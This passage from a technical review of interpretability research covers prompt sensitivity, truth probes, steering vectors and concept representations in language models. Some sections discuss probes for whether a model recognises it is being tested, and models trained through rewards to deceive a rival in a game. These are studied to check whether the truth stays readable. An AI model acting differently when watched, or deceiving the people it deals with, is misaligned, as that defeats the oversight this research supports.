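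In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, which let them compare answers to prompts such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, gave matching answers to 61.1 percent of the pairs of paraphrases, even though it could choose only among plausible answers for each relation. It got 48.1 percent of the facts right with the original sentence, 29.5 percent with every paraphrase and 65.7 percent with at least one. Any of these three figures could be reported as the share of facts that BERT knows. Consistency doesn't show knowledge either, since a baseline that always gave the most common answer was perfectly consistent and 23.1 percent correct.

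The lower-bound argument fails once researchers optimise the prompt. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words around the subject's name with vectors and tuned these on a separate set of facts, which raised BERT's score to 48.6 percent. But prompt optimisation also drew some correct answers from a network with random weights, which could not have stored any facts. A simple word-counting classifier trained on the same facts scored 24.6 percent without a language model. It had learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Part of the result therefore came from the method, as with the photographs in MIMIC's statistics loss.

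Newer models still change their answers when a question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several wordings of each question and generated the answers without random sampling. Automatic checks had confirmed that the wordings meant the same thing. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0 percent of a set of school maths problems in their original wording and 93.6 percent by majority vote over the wordings, but its results differed between wordings for 15 percent of the problems. The 13 models all date from 2025 or earlier, and in the one model family tested at several sizes, the larger models were more consistent.

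Some of this instability does not reflect what a model knows. On a set of hard factual questions, the small model Qwen 3 1.7B was right 1.1 percent of the time with the original wording and 0.6 percent by majority vote, yet the two outcomes differed on 21.8 percent of the questions. Correct answers can account for at most 1.7 percentage points of that disagreement. In the remaining cases, the model must have switched between giving a wrong answer and giving none, so the wording mostly affected whether it guessed.

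Wording can also determine which of two answers a model gives. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested models on questions preceded by a statement that contradicted a memorised fact, such as a country's capital. With a standard question-and-answer template, one 14-billion-parameter model never answered from memory. With a template labelled "of course", it did so 95.0 percent of the time. Anyone who used only the first template might have concluded that the memorised fact had no effect on the model's answers.

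### From a new wording to a new answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analysed how a change of wording reaches the answer. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two wordings produce at one layer, Δh their difference, and y a possible next token, normally the correct answer. If Δh is small, then

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log p(y | h₀) · Δh

The gradient ∇ log p is like the one that an inversion follows, but for the numbers in the hidden state instead of the pixels. The size of a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, which gives an upper limit:

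|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖

The actual change can be much smaller than the limit, because a hidden state can move a long way without affecting the answer. Suppose the gradient is (0.5, 0). A rewording that moves the hidden state by (2, 0) raises the log-probability by 1, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7. A rewording that moves it by (0, 10) leaves the log-probability unchanged, although the limit allows a change of 5.

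In Llama 3.2 3B, the average distance between the hidden states of two wordings grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose middle layers bring images of the same class closer together, and conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they move equivalent prompts apart. The contrast is weaker than it looks because they scaled the image classifier's features to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The language model's distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling. If hidden states get longer with depth, the distance between them will grow even when the angle does not.

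Their intervention is better evidence. They ran the model on wording A, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the state from wording B, and let the later layers finish the computation. They then compared the log-probability of the correct answer with its value in an ordinary run on B. These are the average gaps for Qwen1.5-4B on multiple-choice science questions:

| Where they replaced the hidden state | Gap in log-probability | Equivalent ratio of probabilities |
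|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The gap shrank in the same order in all 11 models and on all four question sets that Liu and Chu tried, though none of the models had more than about 4 billion parameters.

Some of this pattern follows from the design. If they had replaced the states of all the tokens, the rest of the computation would have been identical to the run on B and the gap would have been zero. The remaining gap suggests that they replaced only the state at the last token, so later layers could still get information about wording A from the earlier tokens. After a late replacement, fewer layers remain to do this. On this reading, the effect of the wording is spread over many tokens and reaches the answer gradually, so a probe at one token and one layer captures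 only part of it.

Liu and Chu also found that the template explained more of the variance in the answer's raw score than the question did, in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. A large template effect doesn't necessarily change the answers, because an effect shared by all the options leaves their ranking the same, as with CLIP's templates.

### Directions for truth

Many researchers have trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones, calling the resulting direction a truth direction. Such a probe might detect the phrasing of the statements rather than their truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with classifiers that used only the statements' words. Both were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then tested on statements about translations from Spanish. The word-only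 classifiers had an accuracy of 0.49, about chance, while the probes for two Llama 2 models both reached 0.97.

The probes did much worse when transferred from "larger than" to "smaller than". Using the words alone scored 0.00 on this transfer, perhaps because a rule such as "statements that begin with a big number are true" becomes exactly wrong. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55 and the one for the 13-billion model 0.07, so the smaller model's probe may have relied on something close to that rule.

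The direction a truth probe finds also depends on the prompt around the statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and again with the question "Is the following correct?" in front. For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Probes trained with differently worded instructions to judge correctness had very similar directions. Training noise would have made those directions differ too, so the low similarity between the first two probably reflects a real difference between reading a statement and being asked to judge it.

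Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that probes for whether a model recognises it is being tested depend much more on the exact words. Noël put identical task texts inside six wordings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and took the difference between the mean hidden states for each of the 36 pairings. Directions from different pairings had a cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Directions from the same pairing but separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, so almost none of the disagreement came from the particular tasks. The comparison of knife templates lacked this same-pairing baseline.

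The two results are compatible because the wording plays a different part in each. In the truth probes, true and false statements come with the same instruction, so its shared effect cancels out, as the effect of "Tell me about" did in Lindsey's vectors. The two sides of the contrast in Noël's probes differ only in wording, so the direction includes everything peculiar to the chosen words.

Whether larger models seemed more aware of testing depended on the choice of words. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and probe score was 0.94 with one pairing of test and ordinary-use wordings, and −0.82 with another that changed only the ordinary-use wording. With a single pairing, the reliability of a comparison between models was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited pairings would raise it to 0.541. Noël presents this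 as a fault in the measurement, which leaves open whether the models represent being tested.

### A factuality probe on opposite day

These studies apply each probe to a short prompt, whereas Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed one probe through many turns. They used yes-or-no questions about the model itself and about basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once with each answer already filled in, and recorded the hidden state at the answer. This let them examine answers that Gemma would not have given by itself. They then trained the probe, a logistic regression, to predict from the hidden state whether the answer was factual.

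They summarised its performance with a margin. If φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) is the probe's score for the right answer to question i and φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻) its score for the wrong one,

margin = Σᵢ [ φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻) ]

A right answer that scores 3 and a wrong one that scores −2 add 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 5, so a general drift towards "not factual" doesn't affect the margin. The margin becomes negative only when wrong answers score higher than right ones overall.

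The first test was a short script in which the user declares it opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant then gives two wrong answers, including that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After the request, the probe was much worse at separating right from wrong answers to new science questions, and after the two examples it ranked wrong answers above right ones. A probe for ethics reversed in the same way. Gemma's own accuracy on the general questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent.

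Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had never tracked factuality. In an ordinary chat, the true answer is also the one the assistant should give, so a probe trained on ordinary chats could have learned to detect either property.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolated this ambiguity in a game. The prompt states a secret bit, which the model must report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are always equal, so these trials can't show which one a probe follows. Jayabahu scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random trial with a true bit of 1 above a random trial with a true bit of 0. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking scores 0. In versions of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, probes trained on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials.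 Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the true bit was still recoverable, although the low score alone could have suggested that the models had stopped representing it. However, because the prompt stated the bit, the successful probes may have read only a copy of it.

Lampinen and colleagues applied much the same fix. They added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training set, still labelling the true answers as true, and used the retrained probe for the rest of their main experiments.

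### Conversations that reverse the reading

They then replayed two finished conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One was part of a published exchange in which another model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. After both, the retrained probe still separated right from wrong answers to general questions, but the margin became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

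Gemma's own answers changed along with the probe's readings:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The percentages in the last two rows are consistent with sets of only about 20 questions each. The consciousness questions also require an agreed answer to whether a language model has experiences. Lampinen and colleagues added the chakras conversation partly because its facts are less open to dispute.

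The margin reversed in a similar way in a consciousness conversation with Gemma itself that repeated the user's side almost word for word, so the reversal does not depend on borrowed text. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker effect, and the 4-billion version showed hardly any.

Stories had much less influence. After the assistant wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun at a user's request, the margin for questions about the story barely moved. A story about a language model, also named Gemma, that becomes conscious shifted the margin more, but still far less than the conversations did.

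Lampinen and colleagues also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that finds a truth direction without labels by looking for one that behaves consistently on yes-or-no questions. They kept the 70 of 100 runs that classified at least 90 percent of the general questions correctly with no preceding conversation. After a long conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on general questions. The supervised probe was more stable than these unsupervised ones.

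### Steering in the same conversations

To test whether an intervention's effect also depends on the conversation, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction that predicted, at the token just before the answer, whether the correct answer was "yes". They then steered Gemma by adding this direction to its hidden states. With no earlier conversation, this made "yes" more likely for questions about both topics. After the chakras conversation, it made "yes" less likely for the chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely.

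A vector that passes a test in one long conversation may therefore fail in another. The result does not show that Gemma uses the direction found by the factuality probe, because that direction came from a different token. Before Gemma answers, a direction can influence what it will say, but the factuality probe reads a state in which the answer is already present.

### What could explain the reversal

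The retrained probe may still have tracked something other than factuality. It can't have simply tracked the answer the assistant is supposed to give, because that answer is false on opposite day. But it may have tracked what the assistant would sincerely assert. Opposite day is an announced game, and the instruction itself mentions a "real answer", so in both training contexts the truth matches what the assistant would say if it were not playing. In the chakras conversation, the assistant's sincere claims differ from the truth. A probe for sincere assertion would therefore pass the opposite-day test and reverse on chakras, as the retrained probe did.

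Jayabahu's design suggests a control in which a probe is trained on chakra questions both with and without the conversation, keeping the true labels, and tested on new questions after a different conversation about chakras. If the probe succeeded, the hidden states would still contain the truth, in a direction that the earlier probe missed. Lampinen and colleagues do not report such a probe, and it would be hard to train one with so few questions on each topic.

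Lampinen and colleagues kept the retrained probe fixed during each conversation, so when it gave the same question and answer a new score, the hidden state must have changed. If they had trained a new probe at every turn, the change in score could have come from the probes. Jayabahu showed this problem with 14 variants of the game's instructions for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when each variant had its own probe, but from 0.875 to 1.000 when one fixed probe was used for all of them.

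The general questions are a control here too. Their margins survived the conversations, so neither text length nor a change affecting all hidden states alike can explain the reversal. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, also found that the effect of a context depends on its content. They measured the angle between two vectors from false to true answers, one with an accompanying passage and one without. In four models the vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and drew closer in the middle ones, but never coincided. A passage that contradicted what the model had memorised turned the vector further than one that agreed with it.

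Lampinen and colleagues favour a third account, in which the model takes on whatever role the conversation gives it. Their best evidence is a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn, which would be strange if the conversation had changed its stored knowledge. In another test, they extended the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the assistant criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions then recovered substantially but stayed below zero.

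This account is compatible with the claim that the representation moved, because a role could cause the movement. It is also hard to distinguish from the idea that the probe detects sincere assertion, since both predict that the reading will follow the character. The stories seem to support this account, but they differed from the conversations in subject matter as well as framing. A stricter test would put the same claims about chakras into a story and into the assistant's own replies, and ask the same questions.

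The exchange in which the assistant criticised itself also reduced the margin for general questions, which the chakras conversation had left almost intact. Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of these questions correctly after the self-criticism. The smaller margin fits none of the three accounts neatly, and Lampinen and colleagues had not expected it. They suggest that criticising its own replies may have made the model less confident about later answers, but they have not tested this.

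## Steering vectors extracted with different prompts

Researchers can compare two probe directions by their angle or their scores. With steering vectors, they can also add each one to the hidden states and compare how the model behaves. This helps them judge whether a change of prompt matters, because two directions that look very different may have much the same effect.

### Subtracting matched prompts

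Most steering vectors come from contrastive extraction. The researcher writes pairs of prompts that match except that one shows a behaviour and the other doesn't, subtracts one hidden state from the other in each pair, and averages the differences. Joschka Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of a preference for quick rewards. A question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the impatient answer, and the other with the letter of the patient one. If h is the hidden state at that letter, the vector from N questions is

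s = (1/N) Σᵢ [ h(questionᵢ, impatient answer) − h(questionᵢ, patient answer) ]

To steer the model, the researcher adds λs to the hidden states at the same layer while the model generates its answer, where the number λ sets the strength.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. If the first question gives (5, 2) with the impatient answer and (2, 1) with the patient one, the difference is (3, 1). If the second gives (1, 4) and (0, 5), the difference is (1, −1). The average of the two differences is (2, 0). Subtracting within each pair removes what both copies of a question share, such as the mention of dollars, and averaging tends to cancel what varies from question to question.

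### Seven ways to prompt for one behaviour

Braun wanted to know why such vectors work for some behaviours and fail for others, and whether better prompts would help. Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude, such as seeking power or being interested in science. Each prompt included at least one of three elements: the answer at the end, an instruction to respond in line with the behaviour or against it, and five worked examples. This gives seven prompt types. For each type and behaviour, Braun computed a vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 of 32 and tested it on 500 other questions.

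The vectors for one behaviour often pointed in quite different directions:

| Prompt types compared | Cosine between their vectors |
|---|---|
| All seven types | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Types that include the answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Types that stop before the answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| Types that combine the answer with an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |

When Braun repeatedly drew 200 to 500 pairs for a single prompt type, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other, so the particular questions sampled can't explain the differences between prompt types.

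Braun measured the effect of steering by how much it changed the gap between the two answers' raw scores. On average, all seven prompt types moved the model towards the behaviour, and none was clearly better than the others. Across the 36 behaviours, the effects of different types often had correlations above 0.8, so a behaviour that was hard to steer with one type was usually hard to steer with all of them. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and the type with only the five examples correlated negatively with many of the others.

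Steering moved answers in the wrong direction on 29 to 43 percent of test questions, depending on the prompt type. For individual behaviours the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent, and at 50 percent a vector is as likely to push an answer away from the behaviour as towards it. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar reversal after a long conversation, but these reversals occurred on short questions like those used to extract the vector.

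Braun concludes that the limits of steering come mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, since changing the prompt did not remove them. The best evidence is that steering worked better when the differences from individual questions pointed in similar directions. A typical difference was about twice as long as their average, the steering vector, for the most steerable behaviours. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, because more of the differences cancelled out in the average. If the differences are all equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least. Even a vector that steers well is therefore an average of widely differing directions.

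Adding instructions to the prompts made the differences agree much more closely across pairs. When the prompts had an instruction but no answer, ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full set for most behaviours, but steering did not improve. The agreement may be partly an artefact, because every pair uses the same two instructions and so differs in the same wording. Noël's probes for test awareness had this problem too.

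All seven vectors were also tested in the same way, with a multiple-choice question that stops just before the answer. Braun notes that this may favour vectors extracted from prompts in the same style. The test also doesn't show whether the vectors would still have similar effects on open-ended answers.

### Before and after the answer

The lowest cosine in the table, 0.07, must come from two prompt types, only one of which includes the answer, since all pairs without that difference scored at least 0.25. Braun attributes the difference to the model performing different computations at the two positions.

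When a prompt ends with "(B", Braun reads the hidden state at the letter B. The model is then predicting the token after the answer, probably a closing bracket, so the difference between the two copies' hidden states reflects which answer the text already contains. When the prompt stops before the letter, both copies end with the same token and the model is about to produce the answer. Any difference must then come from the earlier instruction or examples, and it includes the model's preparation for one answer or the other.

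A hidden state read at the answer letter also reflects the letter itself. If c is the contrast in behaviour and d is the difference between the hidden states of B and A, a pair gives c + d when B is the impatient answer and c − d when A is. With equal numbers of both, d cancels from the average, but it remains in every individual difference, so it probably accounts for some of the disagreement between questions.

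Shared text in prompts can also make vectors for different concepts similar. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a network to generate steering vectors from text. When the network received both the concept description and the prompt to be steered, its vectors for different concepts were partly similar because the prompts shared templates. The similarity was much weaker when the network received only the description. Two vectors can therefore have a high cosine similarity because of their prompts, just as two pictures can look alike because of a shared regulariser.

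### Rewording the instruction and changing the question

Braun's prompt types differ in several ways at once. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept one format and varied the instruction and the question separately. It covered 20 concepts, including sycophancy, humour and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposed instructions and 100 questions. Combining every pair with every question gave 500 difference vectors per layer.

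They define alignment, A, as the average cosine between any two of these vectors, and split it into two parts:

A = 0.008 γ + 0.992 λ

Here γ is the average cosine between vectors that share a question but have different instructions, and λ is the average cosine between vectors from different questions. The weights are so unequal because only 1,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs share a question. Robertson and colleagues call the ratio γ/A granularity. If γ is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, A is about 0.501 and granularity is about 1.2. A high value means different instructions give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to the next.

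To measure steering success, they searched for the best layer and strength for each concept. Gemma 3 12B scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they expressed the concept and again for coherence, and they averaged the two scores. Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46 across the 60 combinations of model and concept) and took more trials to steer well.

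A correlation of −0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and some of it may reflect differences between the models. The values listed for Gemma 3 27B alone give a rank correlation of about −0.38, which is not statistically significant with 20 concepts. Two clear exceptions are a tendency to mention charts and graphs, which had a high granularity of 1.11 but a score of 90.7, and apathy, which had a low granularity of 0.82 but a score of only 74.2. Apathy's low score may be due to the judge. When the researchers simply instructed the model to be apathetic, the average score was even lower (63.7) because the judge rated the apathetic answers as incoherent.

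Robertson and colleagues found that the best layer varied widely between concepts, and they argue that many apparent failures of steering come from using one fixed layer and strength. Braun used layer 13 for all 36 behaviours, so some behaviours that seemed resistant to steering might have responded at a different layer.

### How much the wording matters

In an appendix, Robertson and colleagues divide the variance in direction into parts for the instruction, the question and their combination, much like the split proposed earlier for pictures.

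| Model | Instruction | Question | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 38% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 46% | 38% |
| Average | 16% | 42% | 42% |

They describe the instruction's effect as small and the question's effect as a fundamental limit on any single steering vector. In one check on eight concepts, they gave less weight to instructions that behaved inconsistently. The new vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals and scored only 0.1 points higher on average.

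Differences in what each study varied explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and Braun's cosines, which went as low as 0.07. Robertson and colleagues used five instruction pairs that worded the same kind of request differently, and read all of them at the same position. Braun's prompt types differed in whether they contained instructions, examples or an answer, and in where Braun read the hidden state. The variation that Robertson and colleagues measured is closer to that between Braun's most similar types, which had cosines of 0.61 to 0.86.

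A share of 16 percent is also compatible with cosines in that range. Suppose the direction common to all 500 vectors makes up 40 percent of their squared length, and variation around it makes up the rest. The instruction then accounts for 16 percent of the remaining 60 percent, or about 10 percent of the total. Two vectors, each built from one instruction pair by averaging over all 100 questions, will then have a typical cosine of about 0.76. The 40 percent is invented, but the example shows that a small share of the variance can still produce a visible angle.

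Rewording the instruction matters more for a single question, because it changes both the instruction and its combination with the question, which together account for 58 percent. Some of this may be noise, since each combination produced only one answer.

The reading position matters here too. Robertson and colleagues define granularity for the last token of the prompt, but they calculated the variance shares from hidden states averaged over the answer. On Gemma 3 27B, granularity was below 1 for 10 of the 20 concepts, which means that vectors for the same question under different instructions agreed less than vectors in general. With five instruction pairs and 100 questions, this can happen at a layer only if the question accounts for less than about 20 percent of the variance there, but the question's average share for that model was 38 percent. Most likely, the instruction's wording has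 more influence just before the answer begins than over the answer as a whole. If so, the finding that wording matters little depends partly on where one reads the hidden states.

### When different directions have similar effects

Braun's vectors could have similar average effects for at least two reasons, which the approximation Liu and Chu used for rewordings helps distinguish. Applied to steering, the approximation gives the effect of a small steering vector s on question i as roughly gᵢ · s, where gᵢ is the gradient of the difference between the two answers' scores.

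In the first case, the vectors differ only in directions that don't affect the answer. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for every question. The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) then have the same effect, 1, on every question, although their cosine similarity is −0.8.

In the second case, the vectors work on different questions. Suppose one question has the gradient (2, 0) and another has (0, 2). The vector (1, 0) has effects of 2 and 0 on the two questions, and the vector (0, 1) has effects of 0 and 2. Both vectors have an average effect of 1, but neither could replace the other.

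The results for individual questions point towards the second case. The effects of Braun's vectors had mixed correlations across questions, and some were negative. If the vectors had differed only in directions that don't affect the answers, their effects would have matched on each question. The different prompts seem to have produced vectors that influence the answers in partly different ways, and averaging over 500 questions hides this.

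Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a general argument based on the first case. Let J be the matrix that gives the rate at which each output score changes with each number in the hidden state. Adding a small vector v changes the scores by about Jv. If there is another vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

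Infinitely many vectors would then have the same effect as v, and no test of the model's output could identify the true one. The mathematics is sound, but it applies only if some direction has no effect on the rest of the model. Because J changes with the prompt, the same direction would also need to have no effect for every prompt.

Their evidence that such directions are common is weaker. They recorded hidden states for 200 prompts and found that the states varied along only 57 to 139 dimensions. But 200 points can vary along at most 200 dimensions, so at least 95 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions would have looked unused in any case. Later layers may also use directions in which hidden states seldom vary, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that these directions are ignored.

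They also added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector and compared the outputs. Classifier scores for formality, politeness and three other traits differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the usual threshold for a small effect. But the perpendicular vectors had a length of one, while the steering vector was an unscaled average, so they may have been too short to have much effect.

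In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath repeat the comparison with perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, and measure the change in the raw scores for the next token. In Qwen2.5 3B, the steering vector moved these scores by a distance of 44 to 113, depending on the trait, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by a further 41 to 118, so the added direction clearly had an effect. Replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length changed the scores more than adding the perpendicular vector did. Geometry predicts this, because the replacement moves the hidden state √2 times as far. If no direction were special, the perpendicular vector would produce 0.71 times the change that the replacement does. The measured ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. Only the Llama model, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.68, differed much from this prediction.

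These tests support a narrower claim, that a coarse test will treat many directions as equivalent, because outputs can differ considerably in their exact word probabilities and still get the same score for politeness. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) shows that the direction can also change without a change of prompt. In that study, researchers trained steering vectors instead of computing them by subtracting hidden states. When they retrained a vector for the same task with a different random seed, the new vector often had a low cosine similarity with the old one. The trained vectors also had little in common with the vector obtained by subtraction.

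Steering vectors that point in similar directions do not necessarily have a shared effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors extracted from different sets of questions. In Qwen 3.5 9B, their pairwise cosine similarities were 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them did not change the model's behaviour.

Comparing what each vector adds to individual answers would be more revealing. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) steers a model on many instructions and asks another model to name the most prominent concept that appears in each steered answer but not in the unsteered one. It then embeds these descriptions and calculates their average cosine similarity to check whether one vector has a consistent effect. Applied to two impatience vectors extracted with different prompts, the same procedure could show whether both make answers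 impatient or whether one of them, for example, mainly makes answers shorter.

### Concepts that a steering vector does not reach

A steering vector can also fail even when the model holds the relevant information. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) studied prompts with a one-word answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". At each layer, Billa applied the logit lens and recorded how often it ranked the right answer first. A second measure used a small neural network trained to correct the hidden state before the logit lens was applied.

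Billa distinguishes three situations. If even the trained network can't recover the answer, the information is not there yet and no steering method should work. If the network succeeds but the plain logit lens fails, the information is present in a form that doesn't match the model's output, and a vector made by subtraction has little effect. If the logit lens succeeds, such a vector usually works.

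In Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens recovered no answers in layers 0 to 15 for any of five types of task. The trained network recovered 91 percent of the answers about sequences, such as the days of the week, at layer 5. In five models, the rank correlation between the logit lens's best accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each. Sets where both values were near zero raised these correlations. Without those sets, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in three others.

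In one demonstration, the aim was to steer completions about London towards Paris. When Gemma 2 2B was steered at layer 22, it continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same procedure at layer 13, in the middle of the model, had no effect.

In the second situation, a linear probe classified more than 93 percent of cases correctly at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect, so Billa's description of the information as nonlinear can be misleading. A straight boundary separated most of the cases, but moving a hidden state across it did not change the answer. At the earliest layers, the probe may also have been picking up words in the prompt rather than an answer the model had computed.

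According to Billa, a vector worked best when the logit lens would have translated it into the target word. This limits what successful steering can show, because steering at a late layer may work mainly by raising the score of the word "Paris", with little use of the model's other associations with the city. Multiple-choice tests like Braun's carry a similar risk, since a vector can succeed by changing the scores of two answer tokens.

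## Concept representations that survive a change of format

Most probes and steering vectors come from whole hidden states, which mix everything the model has computed for a token up to that layer. Even if a hidden state changes with the format of a query, part of it might stay the same. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for such a part among the model's attention heads.

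An attention head is a small unit within a layer that collects information from earlier tokens and adds a vector to the current token's hidden state. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 of them. If h is the hidden state, a the output of one head and MLP the output of the layer's other main component, then

h after the layer = h before the layer + MLP + Σ a

where the sum runs over the layer's heads. Because the outputs simply add up, a researcher can study or replace the output of one head at a time.

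### Two ways to choose heads

Activation patching measures whether a head helps to cause the right answer. Opiełka and colleagues gave the model examples of a relation, such as hot → cold and big → small, followed by a new word, "clean". In a corrupted version, the examples became house → cold and eagle → small, which have no relation in common. They ran the model on the corrupted prompt, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and calculated

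causal effect = P(right answer, with the replacement) − P(right answer, without it)

If the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" from 0.05 to 0.30, the head's effect is 0.25. In 2024, Todd and colleagues introduced the Function Vector, which is the sum of the outputs of the few heads with the largest average effects.

Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, ignores the model's answer and looks at how a head's outputs group. The researcher records the head's output for many prompts and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. The score is then

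concept score = rank correlation between each pair's similarity and its label (1 for the same concept, 0 for different concepts)

An attention head has a high concept score if its outputs are similar for two antonym prompts, even when one is in French and the other is a multiple-choice question. A Concept Vector is the sum of the outputs of the few heads with the highest scores.

### The first test

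The method first appeared in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), a smaller study of Llama 3.1 by the same three researchers. They call a representation f invariant if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every change t to the input x that preserves the concept, such as a change of language or format. Their Concept Vectors, built from three heads, were nearly invariant. Vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

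The Concept Vectors could indicate the right concept even when the model answered wrongly. Concept Vectors from French antonym prompts steered the model about as well as those from English ones. Concept Vectors and Function Vectors from multiple-choice prompts both had almost no steering effect.

The method also failed to find some concepts. No head had a concept score above 0.16 for "previous" or "next", compared with a maximum of 0.75 for the verbal concepts. The 70-billion-parameter model still answered 98 percent of questions about the previous or next item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week. It did much worse on puzzles that required finding the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, and the researchers link this weakness to the missing representation. They acknowledge that the model might represent these concepts in a nonlinear form that cosine similarity can't detect.

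### Seven relations in three formats

The 2026 study covered seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each appeared in open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French), and multiple-choice questions in English. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5.

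The concept score in this design depends strongly on agreement across formats, as a simple calculation shows. A head that ranked every same-concept pair above every other pair would score about 0.60, the maximum when only a seventh of the pairs share a concept. A head that grouped concepts perfectly within each format but not across formats would score about 0.20.

Function Vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, Function Vectors from prompts of the same question type had an average cosine of 0.90, and they grouped by format rather than concept. This grouping remained when the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with the word itself, so it was not just an effect of answering with letters. Concept Vectors grouped mainly by concept but kept some information about format, with an average cosine of 0.55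 within a question type.

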